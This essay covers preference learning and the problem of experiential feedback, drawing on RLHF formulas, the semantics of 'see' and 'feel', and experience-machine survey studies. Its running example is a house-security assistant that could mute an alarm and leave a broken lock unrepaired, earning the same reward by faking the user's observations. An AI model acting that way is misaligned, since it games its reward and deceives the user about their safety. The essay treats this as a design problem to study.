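# Learning world-state objectives from human feedback phrased in first-person experiential terms

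## How preference learning turns feedback into an objective

Preference learning gives an AI system a goal that nobody has managed to write down. People judge examples of the system's behaviour, a program fits a scoring function to those judgements, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores well. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one of several stages in training today's language models.

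People often give a preference-learning system feedback about themselves, such as what they want to see, how they want to feel, or whether an answer pleased them. Experiential feedback is a request, rating or comparison in which people describe what they see or feel, or expect to see or feel. A world-state objective is a goal that scores the state of the world, whether or not anyone perceives it. People who give experiential feedback usually have some state of the world in mind too, and the system has to turn their description of the experience into a goal it can pursue.

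An assistant looks after the security of a house. It can work the locks, call a locksmith, mute the alarm and send messages to its user's phone. The user has told it "I want to feel safe at home" and "I want to see the door locked". One evening the bolt on the front door stops catching, and the alarm starts sending a warning to the phone every few minutes. The assistant can get the lock repaired. It can also mute the alarm, which would stop the warnings.

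The user's words might describe the state (the door's actual condition), the observation (what the phone shows), or the experience (the user's feeling of safety or unease).

| What the assistant does | State of the door | Observation on the phone | Experience of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Does not lock | Repeated warnings | Uneasy |
| Gets the lock repaired | Locks | Quiet | Feels safe |
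| Mutes the alarm | Does not lock | Quiet | Feels safe |

Repairing the lock and muting the alarm have the same result except for the state of the door. A system that learns only from what the phone shows, or from how the user feels that evening, gets no feedback that favors the repair. Muting the alarm also takes less effort.

Experience and measured state also differ in less contrived cases, and the experience is not always at fault. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had eleven people adjust the timing of a motorised hip brace by feel until they liked it, which took about eleven minutes on average. Walking with the preferred setting used 16.6 percent less energy than walking with the brace switched on but giving no push. Shifting the timings away from the preferred ones by up to 8 percent of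 a stride did not significantly change the saving. The wearers thus preferred particular settings within a range where measured energy use did not clearly differ, and Schäfer and colleagues suppose that comfort influenced the choice. This does no harm to someone who wants a brace that feels right, but someone who wants to feel safe is much worse off if they feel safe behind a door that does not lock.

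### From comparisons to a trained policy

The modern form of the method dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. They could also rate the two as equal or say that they could not compare them. These contractors were evaluators, meaning people whose feedback trains the system, whether or not they also use it.

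A neural network, called the reward model, then learned to predict the evaluators' choices and served as the training objective. The policy is the rule by which the system picks its next action from what it has observed so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error until its behaviour earns high scores from the reward model. In the 2017 experiments, these steps ran at the same time, and new clips from the improving policy went back to the contractors. Collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

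The reward model reduces how much feedback people have to give. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can realistically review. By using a reward model in place of a human judge, Christiano and colleagues needed human judgements on less than one percent of the system's interactions. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no ready-made reward function, with about an hour of feedback.

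Preference learning for language models uses the same components, applied to text. An evaluator reads a prompt and two responses and chooses one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), explains that developers usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that gives a single number. The policy is the language model itself. Its training also includes a penalty for drifting far from an earlier version, because unrestricted optimization of the score tends to exploit the reward model's errors.

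### The comparison formula

Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how evaluators choose. The usual one, in the notation of Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (G(A) − G(B))).

A and B are two courses of events, such as two clips or two evenings with the security assistant. P is the probability that the evaluator picks A. G is the return of a course of events, which is the sum of the rewards at each step, sometimes with less weight on later steps. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability and maps 0 to one half. The positive number β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the course of events with the higher return.

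In Lambert's thermostat example, the thermostat earns a reward of 1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. If the room is in range at four of five checks on evening A and two of five on evening B, then G(A) = 4 and G(B) = 2. With β = 1, the formula gives sigmoid(2) = 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88, so an evaluator would choose A in about 88 of 100 such comparisons. With β = 0.5, the probability of choosing A drops to about 0.73. This probability approaches 0.5 as β approaches zero and 1 as β grows without limit.

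This model assumes that people's mistakes are random. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that they are often systematic. For example, people judge the same options differently when they are described differently, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A richer model of the evaluator might help account for these patterns, but it would not by itself settle what the evaluator was choosing between.

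Training uses the formula to infer the unknown returns from the recorded choices, by searching for a function G that would have made those choices likely. If evaluators pick A 88 times in 100, the fitted returns should differ by about 2 divided by β. The penalty for a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. With β = 1 again, the penalty is about 0.13 if the model put the chosen evening ahead by 2, and about 2.13 if it put that evening behind by 2. The program adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty across all comparisons.

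Comparisons can determine only differences in return. If 10 is added to the return of both evenings, the probability is still 0.88. This limit is harmless because adding the same constant to every course of events doesn't change their ranking. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that unlimited comparisons determine G up to such a constant, and therefore the best policy, if evaluators choose as the formula describes and see everything that happens. The user with the muted alarm doesn't meet the second condition.

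### What the score is a score of

The formula doesn't specify whether G is about states, observations or experiences. In the thermostat example, the 4 and 2 came from the temperature of the room. They could also have come from the number on the thermostat's display, which a fault might have frozen at 70, or from asking the occupant at each check whether the room felt comfortable and counting the yes answers. The formula returns 0.88 for 4 and 2 in all three cases.

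Designers partly determine what the learned objective is about when they choose the reward function's inputs, and their choices have differed. Christiano and colleagues made reward a function of the system's observations and actions, and in the Atari games a function of the last four observations. Lang and colleagues define reward on states of the world and treat the evaluator's observations separately. In a chat system, the reward model takes in the conversation and the candidate reply, so the state of a door, for example, can affect the reward only if someone has mentioned it.

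A reward model's inputs limit what it can learn, because it gives identical scores to any two courses of events that produce identical inputs. If the security assistant's reward model receives only the phone's message log, it must give the evening with the repaired lock and the evening with the muted alarm the same score, however many comparisons the designers collect. If it also receives the assistant's actions, or a reading from a sensor in the bolt, it can score the two evenings differently.

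A reward model that has the state among its inputs can still end up scoring appearances, because training fits it to whatever the evaluators preferred. If they preferred quiet evenings without knowing why the evenings were quiet, the model would give little weight to the bolt sensor. Conversely, a model that works only from observations will track the state well enough as long as the observations are accurate.

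### The forms experiential feedback takes

Spoken requests are the most direct form. In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) built a home assistant that sorts requests into direct commands ("Turn on bedroom light"), indirect ones ("The room is too hot") and ambiguous ones ("I want to relax"). In practice, these categories overlap. *PEC-Home* (2026), a study of home commands that increasingly leave details out, includes a request that gives the room, device, temperature and hour, then adds that the speaker wants it comfortable. A shorter version omits the temperature and leaves "Make it comfortable for tonight" as the instruction.

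AdaHome's handling of "I want to relax" is a small example of how feedback becomes an objective. The system proposes device settings, and the user approves or corrects them before they take effect. It then stores the gist of the request with the settings, each recorded as on or off. When it gets a similar request, it takes a weighted vote over up to ten stored cases, with a week-old case counting about half as much as a new one. The request describes an experience, but the system learns which devices to turn on or off. Because the user approves the settings before the lights change, the system stores a guess about what would be relaxing and doesn't record whether it was.

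Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come without words, so designers have to decide what they mean. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) list a thumbs-up as a sign that a response was helpful or accurate, and a "love" reaction as a sign that it was emotionally resonant. On that interpretation, users mostly judge the answer with a thumbs-up and report something about themselves with a "love" reaction, but nothing makes them use the buttons that way. Nie and colleagues found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators.

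In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another team at Meta (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a love reaction, which about one message in a thousand does. They added this score to the training objective with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the lighter weight raised love reactions by 9.7 percent and the heavier one by 28 percent. The model's tone became more bubbly, and its helpfulness score fell further as the weight on love reactions increased. Optimizing too hard for them produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Han and colleagues acknowledge that love reactions are a proxy for satisfaction. Their result clearly shows that training moves whatever quantity the designers score, here a user's expression of warmth.

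People often give satisfaction scores by rating a single answer from 1 to 5, though Lambert notes that developers mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want assistants to learn from users who say whether a cake was tasty, how tired they are after exercise or how much a headache hurts. They prefer such reports to an expert's opinion of the recipe or treatment because users give them after experiencing the consequences. This is a strong argument for cake, since taste is most of what people want from it. But the same method would also accept reports of feeling safe, and the user with the muted alarm would sincerely give a positive one. Silver and Sutton also suggest using a user's satisfaction to correct how the system combines its other signals, such as heart rate or hours of sleep. In the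 house with the broken bolt, the system would then adjust how much weight it gives the bolt sensor based on how content the user is.

It can also be unclear whose contentment a choice reflects, because many evaluators judge conversations that other people had. A contractor who compares two replies to "I want to feel safe at home" can consult their own feelings or try to imagine the writer's, and the recorded choice doesn't show which they did. Lambert lists whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers as an open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman. The worry is that prompt writers reward flattery. Having someone else judge the answers removes the writer's vanity from the data, but it also removes the writer's experience.

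Two questions therefore need answers before a reward model is chosen. The first is whether a user who says "I want to feel safe" wants the feeling itself, the secure door it signals, or the feeling because the door is secure. The second is who "I" refers to when one person speaks, another rates and the assistant acts.

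## What "I want to see" and "I want to feel" can mean

"I want to see" and "I want to feel" can express different wishes. On the state reading, the speaker wants the world to be a certain way, and the experience is only a sign that it is. A voter who says "I want to see more women in parliament" wants the membership of parliament to change, and would count the wish as fulfilled without ever watching a debate. On the experience reading, the speaker wants the experience itself to change. A patient who says "I want to feel less pain" would take a drug that dulled the pain and left its cause alone. On the perception reading, the speaker wants something to be true and wants to experience it as a result. A father who says "I want to see my daughter graduate" wants her to graduate and wants to watch it happen.

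Both requests from the house with the broken bolt, to see the door locked and to feel safe, allow all three readings.

### What the verb settles

Someone can see that the door is locked only if it is locked, but they can feel safe whether or not it is. A listener can therefore infer something about the state of the world from the verb, though less than it first appears.

English has two main ways to report that someone saw something happen. The encyclopedia article *Situations in Natural Language Semantics* illustrates them with "Beryl saw Meryl feed the animals" and "Beryl saw that Meryl fed the animals". In both cases Meryl did feed the animals, but only the version with "that" depends on how Beryl understood the scene. Suppose Beryl saw Meryl sprinkle a white powder on someone's dinner, and the powder was poison. Then Beryl saw Meryl sprinkle poison, whether or not Beryl knew what it was,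 but it doesn't follow that she saw *that* Meryl was sprinkling poison. Mulligan (1999) makes the same distinction in *Perception, Particulars and Predicates*, arguing that simply seeing a thing requires no judgement about it, while seeing that something is so does.

A user could see the locked door without being able to tell that the bolt has caught, and would still lie awake. An accurate phone message could let a user in another city see that the door is locked without seeing the door itself.

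Ordinary speakers draw a strong inference from "she sees that it is raining" to "it is raining". Degen and Tonhauser, in *Are there factive predicates?*, tested "see" and 19 other verbs and phrases by presenting a statement as true and asking whether the claim inside it followed. When 375 people answered yes or no, "see" did as well as clear entailments, such as the one from "managed to solve the problem" to "solved the problem". In a version where 259 people answered on a sliding scale, "see" scored reliably lower than those entailments, though still near the top. "Know" also scored lower than the entailments on that scale, so the gap is not specific to "see".

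"See" can also be used without implying that the thing seen is real. Rochette and Rodrigues (2004) point out that "John can see Mary leaving the party" may mean that John is watching her go or that he is imagining it. Requests can have the same ambiguity. Someone who tells a design assistant "I want to see the living room in green" probably wants a picture, not to have the room painted.

"Feel safe", "look" and "seem" work differently, because a door can look locked, and its owner can feel safe, when it is unbolted. But "feel" can also report an event, as in "I felt the bolt catch", just as "see" does in "I saw Meryl feed the animals". The difference depends on whether the words after the verb describe the world or the speaker's condition.

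| If this is true | Must the door be locked? | Must the user have an experience? |
|---|---|---|
| "The door is locked" | Yes | No |
| "I see the door locked" | Yes | Yes |
| "The door looks locked to me" | No | Yes |
| "I feel safe" | No | Yes |

If we read the user's two requests literally, muting the alarm may well satisfy the request to feel safe, but not the request to see the door locked, because the door is not locked.

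An assistant that followed the literal meaning would still sometimes add requirements that speakers don't care about and miss ones that they do. The voter's sentence literally requires her to see the new members of parliament, but she doesn't care whether she does. The sentence about feeling safe doesn't literally require a lock, but most people who said it would be furious to learn that theirs was broken. "See" is good evidence that the speaker cares about the state, though not about whether they also care about seeing it. Because "feel" names an experience, it doesn't establish whether the state matters to them.

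The word "want" adds another uncertainty. According to *Reasoning About Want* (2022), people who hear that someone wants something infer by default that it is not yet the case. From "I want to see the door locked", an assistant can infer that the user does not currently see the door locked. This could be because the door is open, or because it is locked but the user is in bed and can't see it. The assistant should get the door locked in the first case and send a photograph of it in the second.

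### Tasty, fun and comfortable

Some words, such as "fun" and "tasty", describe a thing by the experience it gives people. Lasersohn (2005) calls them "predicates of personal taste" in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*. Whether a chili is tasty depends on who is eating it, while whether it contains pork is a matter of fact, even if a diner has to judge it by the flavour. "Comfortable", which appeared in the home commands of *PEC-Home*, behaves like "tasty". A room at 21 degrees may be comfortable for only some of the people in it, although the temperature is the same for everyone.

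Lasersohn argues that when John says the chili is tasty and Mary says it isn't, they are discussing the same claim, which is true or false only relative to a person, called the judge. If "tasty" were short for "tasty to me", people could never contradict each other about food, just as Mary can't contradict John's "I'm a doctor" by replying "No, I'm not a doctor".

The judge is usually the speaker, but doesn't have to be. In an example from Stephenson's *A Parallel Account of Epistemic Modals and Predicates of Personal Taste*, Sam watches his cat devour a new brand of cat food and says it is tasty, though he has no intention of trying it. Stephenson proposes that the sentence contains an unspoken pronoun that refers to the cat. A parent who asks for a comfortable nursery is likewise thinking of the baby, so an assistant has to work out whose experience counts as well as what the speaker wants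 from it.

Listeners can also learn something about a speaker's past from taste words. If a guest at a party says that the crème caramel is delicious, everyone will assume that the guest has tried it. Ninan (2014) named this assumption in *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference*. The acquaintance inference also arises if the guest says that the crème caramel is *not* delicious. It disappears when the speaker hedges, so "It might be delicious" and "I believe it's delicious, but I haven't tried it yet" both sound natural.

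Researchers disagree about why the inference arises. On one account, speakers should assert only what they know, and people can know how something tastes only by tasting it. Ninan (2024), in *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*, objects with the case of a guest who tried one of two desserts and can't say which. The guest can properly say that one or the other is delicious, and listeners will infer that the guest tasted at least one. Yet the guest doesn't know which dessert is delicious, so the account doesn't explain the inference. Another account treats the tasting as a presupposition, like the past smoking in "Sue stopped smoking". But "Sue might have stopped smoking" still implies that she used to smoke, whereas "it might be delicious" doesn't imply that the speaker has tasted it.

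Ninan's own proposal starts from a record of what a person has tasted and whether they liked it. Suppose a guest liked the crème caramel, disliked the sponge cake and hasn't tasted the apple tart. The blank for the tart could be filled in with either "liked" or "disliked", and the guest may assert a sentence only if it is true both ways. "The tart is delicious" is true one way and false the other, so the guest can assert neither it nor its denial. "Either the tart is delicious or it isn't" is true both ways, so anyone can assert it. The rule limits only what people may assert, so a tart that nobody has tasted can still be delicious.

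That last point also applies to requests. Anand and Korotkova, in *Acquaintance content and obviation*, found that the future tense affects plain taste words differently from phrases that name the taster. A person can say that a cake will be delicious and add that they have never tried it. If they say it will be delicious *to them*, they can still add this, but they imply that they will try it. If wishes work like predictions, "I want the guest room to be comfortable" can be fulfilled even if nobody stays in the room, while "I want to find the guest room comfortable" can be fulfilled only if the speaker spends time there. In both cases, comfort depends on how the room feels to someone, but only the second speaker is asking to have that feeling.

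### A formula for the readings

A small formula makes the three readings precise. Let x be 1 if the state holds and 0 if it does not. Let e be 1 if the experience occurs and 0 if it does not. The value u that the speaker puts on the outcome is

u = a·x + b·e + c·x·e.

The coefficient a is the value of the state by itself, b is the value of the experience by itself, and c is the extra value of having both. For the house, x is 1 if the door locks and e is 1 if the user feels safe.

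| Outcome | x | e | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bolt is broken and the user is uneasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bolt works, but false warnings keep the user uneasy | 1 | 0 | a |
| The bolt is broken, the alarm is mute and the user feels safe | 0 | 1 | b |
| The bolt works and the user feels safe | 1 | 1 | a + b + c |

Only a is non-zero on a pure state reading, only b on a pure experience reading, and only c on a pure perception reading. "I want to see the northern lights" is close to a pure perception reading, because few travellers care whether the lights appear when nobody is there to see them, and few would be content with a projection that fooled them. The father at the graduation wants his daughter to graduate even if he is stuck at an airport, so a is positive, and he wants to be there when she does, so c is positive too.

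Coefficients can also be negative. For example, b is negative for a user who would rather lie awake knowing about the bolt than sleep soundly not knowing.

Writing u(x, e) for the value of each outcome, the coefficients follow by subtraction:

- a = u(1, 0) − u(0, 0)
- b = u(0, 1) − u(0, 0)
- c = u(1, 1) − u(1, 0) − u(0, 1) + u(0, 0)

The comparison formula from preference learning could be used to estimate these values from a user's choices. Suppose β is 1 and the user repeatedly compares each of the other three outcomes with the broken bolt and the unease. The user picks the working bolt with false warnings 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in value of about 1. The user picks the muted alarm 50% of the time, a difference of 0, and the working bolt with peace of mind 95% of the time, a difference of about 3. Then a is 1, b is 0 and c is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2. If β is unknown, the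 choices still show that c is twice a, because β multiplies every difference equally.

A ranking of the outcomes alone gives the signs of a and b, but often not the sign of c. A user who values the feeling for its own sake will prefer a working bolt with peace of mind to one without it, even when c is zero.

### When state and experience merely coincide

The term x·e records that the state and the experience both occurred. The perception reading also requires that the experience occurred *because* the state held.

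Suppose the father is abroad on graduation day and opens the university's video stream. By mistake, the university is streaming a recording of the previous day's rehearsal, and he watches his daughter cross the stage in her gown just as she is crossing the real stage. She graduates, so x is 1. He has the experience of watching her graduate, so e is 1. The formula gives him the full a + b + c, yet he has not seen his daughter graduate, and he would be upset to find out.

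The repair is to replace x·e with a variable k, which is 1 only if the state holds, the experience occurs and the state brings the experience about:

u = a·x + b·e + c·k.

Whenever k is 1, x·e is 1, but x·e can also be 1 when k is 0. There are now five outcomes to compare, because state and experience can occur together with or without the link. Together they are worth a + b without the link and a + b + c with it, so the link adds c.

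In the house example, the causal link also has a practical use. Suppose the phone app froze a month ago while showing "Locked", and tonight the door happens to be locked. The user is as safe tonight, and feels as safe, as they would with a working app. But if the bolt slips tomorrow, the frozen app will still show "Locked". A user may want the link only so that they find out when something changes. The father wants the link even though no later event depends on whether the stream was live.

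### Two test questions

Two of the comparisons are easy to put in plain words:

- Would you want it if you never saw it?
- Would you want the experience without it?

If someone answers yes to the question about never seeing it, a is positive, and if they answer yes to the question about the experience alone, b is positive. The voter would want more women in parliament even if she never saw them there, but she would not value a false impression that they had arrived. The patient would accept relief that left the damaged nerve unchanged, but would see no point in a change to the nerve that left the pain as it was. The traveller answers no to both questions, so c is the only source of value.

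"Never saw it" must mean that the speaker never finds out in any way. The voter may skip every debate and still enjoy reading the election results, which is also an experience. People who consider the question about the experience alone know that the door in the example is broken, while the person in the example doesn't. Their answer is therefore a judgement about being deceived, and it may differ from what they would report while deceived.

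The two questions also don't distinguish the father from the voter, because both give the same answers. The father would want his daughter to graduate even if he never saw it, and he wouldn't want the illusion that she had. To tell the two apart, someone has to ask whether seeing the event would add anything, given that it is going to happen. It would for the father, who would pay for a flight to be there, but not for the voter, who wouldn't pay for a seat in the public gallery.

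Ordinary feedback seldom contains the answers, largely because state and experience usually go together. On most evenings the door locks and the user feels safe, or it doesn't lock and the user is uneasy. Comparing those evenings gives only the sum a + b + c. Even on the evening with the broken bolt, the assistant had only three of the four outcomes to choose from, since nobody considered repairing the bolt and leaving the warnings on. The user's preferences among those three would give b and a + c, which is not enough to separate the state reading from the perception reading.

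People rarely give feedback on states they never experience. The acquaintance inference reflects a habit of calling things delicious or comfortable only after trying them, so a user's ratings have gaps for everything untried. A reward model has to fill those gaps, and the ratings don't determine how.

People do give feedback on illusions, but they rate them as though they were real. Suppose the user whose coefficients were 1, 0 and 2 rates each evening by how it seemed. A calm evening gets a 3, whether the bolt works or the alarm is mute, and an uneasy evening gets a 0, whether the bolt is broken or the warnings are false. Subtracting as before gives a = 0, b = 3 and c = 0, which are the coefficients of someone who wants only the feeling, even though this user gives the feeling alone no value.

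## Whether people want the experience or the state

Hypothetical choices can reveal whether people want the experience or the state, which is unclear from their ratings of a deceptive evening, because the person choosing knows in advance which option involves an illusion. Philosophers have posed such choices since 1974, and researchers have counted people's answers in the last two decades.

### Nozick's experience machine

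Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give people any experience they desired. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, but it would seem to them that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once inside they would not know they were in a tank. In his 1989 version, people choose once, for the rest of their lives.

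Nozick wanted to isolate whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside, so he asked readers to ignore whether the experience machine is feasible. In his thought experiment, everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after them. The alternative to plugging in is not a life of torture, since that might lead even someone who cared about reality to plug in.

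Robert Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into a machine that would give them any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. He argued that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone who had floated in the tank for years was neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind.

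Nozick's 1989 text adds a case without the experience machine. Someone takes pride in their art, marriage and children, but never finds out that the critics are only pretending to admire the work, the spouse is having affairs and the children detest their parent. Nozick thought few people would wish this life on their own children, however happy it felt. The deceived person enjoys these things because they seem real, and wants them to be real.

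In the formula from the previous section, a is the value of the state, b is the value of the experience, and c is the extra value of having the experience because the state holds. The machine supplies the experience without the state, so a person's refusal to use it suggests that a or c is positive, but doesn't show which.

Nozick's "result machine" would produce in the world whatever results its user would have produced, so a novel they would have written would exist and a friend they would have helped would get help. Someone who valued only states and experiences could combine it with the experience machine and lose nothing. Nozick still found the machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. He wanted people to both respond to the world and change it. This is close to the perception reading, with action added.

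### Counting the refusals

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students in philosophy and marketing classes, and 66 of them (84 percent) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version and found that 71 percent preferred reality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

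Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill, and the share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 percent. The pill makes people feel much better but doesn't change how they perceive the world, so they would still see their actual friends and front door. In the house with the broken bolt, a sedative would work like the pill, because the user would feel calm but could still read the warnings. Muting the alarm is more like the machine, because it removes the evidence. The two results suggest that people object more to false evidence than to unearned calm, although the pill's greater familiarity may also explain some of the difference.

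Some people refused the machine for reasons that the scenario rules out. By Weijers's count, 34 percent of those who refused showed "imaginative resistance", such as worrying that the machine would break down. Another 10 percent showed "overactive imagination", such as calling the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this second count unfair, because artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out. Excluding both groups would still leave about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, a refusal rate of 74 percent.

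Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. Löhr (2018) found such failures of imagination in 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 percent of the lay people who did. Philosophers were only slightly more consistent across different versions of the scenario.

One philosopher in Löhr's study refused to plug into the experience machine because "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Researchers count this answer as a mistake because Nozick said that others wouldn't need looking after, and because they are asking what would be best for the person who plugs in. Research on what people *want* should treat the answer as valid, since a parent who stays out of the machine for a child's sake wants the child to be all right, which is a state of the world. Telling survey participants to ignore their families excludes one of the most common reasons for caring about states.

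### How much of the result is attachment to the status quo

People may also refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, including their current lives. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites experiments in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap it for the other. Only about 10 percent swapped, although about half should have received the item they liked less by chance.

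De Brigard (2010) tested for status quo bias by reversing Nozick's choice. Participants imagined learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 percent would leave if they knew nothing about their real life, 13 percent if they would return to a maximum-security prison, and 50 percent if they would return to life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Someone who cared only about pleasure, or only about reality, would presumably have chosen Monaco, but half chose to stay in the machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes the reluctance to plug in partly to status quo bias, along with risk aversion.

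Some accounts overstate how much reversing the choice changes the result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the share who chose reality in the reversed choice as 13 percent, but that figure comes from the prison case. The case that leaves reality undescribed is a fairer comparison. In that case 54 percent chose reality, compared with Weijers's 84 percent for the original choice. Even this 30-point drop compares two different groups of students, and De Brigard had only 24 in each case, as Weijers (2018) points out in *Experience Machine Experiments*.

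Weijers tried to remove the distortions one at a time. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), he estimates that removing irrelevant details from the scenario reduced the preference for reality by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do reduced it by another 12, and saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine reduced it by 12 more. In this last version, 55 percent of the 77 students chose the machine for the stranger, while 45 percent chose reality even though nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine.

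Smith (2011) doubts that the attachment is irrational. Someone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses all their friends and the place they know, and it makes sense to want to keep them. Smith compared cases in which people who left had to start again with cases in which reality contained everyone they knew. Weijers accepts that these losses may have made the bias look larger than it was, but thinks some of it remains.

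Smith also objects that people filling in a questionnaire are not in the position of someone who actually has to decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that calm respondents may judge better. This reply is reasonable if the question is what would be good for people, but weaker if the question is what they would choose.

Weijers later tested how much relationships matter to people, using paid online workers in the United States. In one version, the machine offered a more enjoyable life without illness, populated by simulated people. Of 140 respondents, 42 percent thought they should accept. Another 101 respondents read that all their friends and family had already entered separate machines, so real contact with them was over whether or not the respondent accepted. Of these, 68 percent would accept.

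Weijers concludes that people care less about reality than about other people. But whether a friend is real is also a fact about the world. Many of those who stayed out in the first version apparently wanted contact with particular people, and had less reason to stay out once that was impossible. This fits everyday requests, where people want specific things, such as a particular door to be locked or their own daughter to graduate, and hardly anyone asks for contact with reality in general.

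Attitudes may also change as virtual reality becomes familiar. In the first of these two samples, people who were more interested in virtual reality were more willing to plug in, as were people who had felt depressed during the past week. Weijers warns that he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

### When the illusion is no more pleasant

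In Weijers's stranger case, the machine offers much more pleasure than reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that people could choose the machine and still think that reality has value, just less than that much pleasure has. He therefore rewrote the case so that the person in it, Boris, would be equally happy either way. Of 81 online respondents, 73 chose reality for him. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

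Rowland offered no option for people who thought the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a severe flaw. Rowland answers that he asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. People who were indifferent should also have split about evenly between the options.

The encyclopedia's other criticism is harder to answer. Someone who is 99 percent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality if they give up nothing by doing so, in case they are wrong. Such a choice can therefore show that people prefer reality, but not how strongly.

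| Choice | Respondents | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Own life, or Nozick's machine | 79 students | 84% |
| Leave a machine for an undescribed reality | 24 students | 54% |
| Leave a machine for wealth in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Leave a machine for prison | 24 students | 13% |
| For a stranger: real life, or a much more enjoyable machine | 77 students | 45% |
| Own life, or a more enjoyable machine | 140 online workers | 58% |
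| The same, with friends and family already in machines | 101 online workers | 32% |
| For a stranger: real life, or an equally happy machine | 81 online workers | 90% |

Most of these results make sense if people weigh reality against other things they value. Suppose the machine's extra pleasure is worth p. A real life in which the state and the experience go together is worth a + b + c, and the machine is worth b + p, so people should choose reality when a + c is greater than p. In Rowland's case p is zero, and nearly everyone chooses reality. When p is large, as in Weijers's stranger case, people are divided. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, likewise treats people's answers as calculations about trade-offs, and suggests this is why they vary so much.

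The choice between repairing the lock and muting the alarm is closest to Rowland's case, because the user feels equally safe either way. Even if the 90 percent reflects only a weak preference, that is enough to favour the repair unless the locksmith is very expensive.

Most of these surveys took place in English-speaking countries. Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being was attached to a machine that gave constant, heroin-like pleasure but no simulated world. Only 5.3 percent called it a good future to aim for. This supports the view that people want more than pleasure, but the respondents may have wanted interesting experiences rather than real ones.

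### Choosing what won't make you happiest

People also face more ordinary choices between how they expect to feel and what else they want. For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. Across 13 scenarios, they asked which of two options people would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. Most respondents answered both questions, but some answered only one. One scenario was a choice between a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with six.

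Choice and predicted happiness agreed 83 percent of the time, and predicted happiness was the best single predictor of choice. Both the experience reading and the state reading predict this, so it isn't strong evidence for the experience reading. On the state reading, someone who wants to live near their friends will usually expect to be happier there because they will have got what they wanted.

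Among the Cornell students, 23 percent expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the higher salary, and only 1 percent did the reverse. If carelessness explained these mismatches, they should have gone both ways about equally, as they did when students chose between an apple and an orange.

The gap was widest when students chose between a career that followed their interests and a more practical one. Leaving aside those who expected no difference, 62 percent thought they would be happier following their interests, but only 30 percent would choose that career. A career adviser trained on answers to the happiness question would recommend the interesting career to many students who would turn it down.

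Besides their own happiness, the considerations that best explained people's choices were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. A family's happiness is a state of the world beyond the chooser's own experience. A sense of purpose is harder to classify, since it may be a feeling. These choices show that people want more than their own happiness, but not that everything else they want is a state of the world.

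The disagreements might also be mistakes. Benjamin and colleagues mention a theory that people give too little weight to their feelings and too much to things they can count, such as salary. On that theory, some of the students who chose the money would have chosen wrongly by their own standards.

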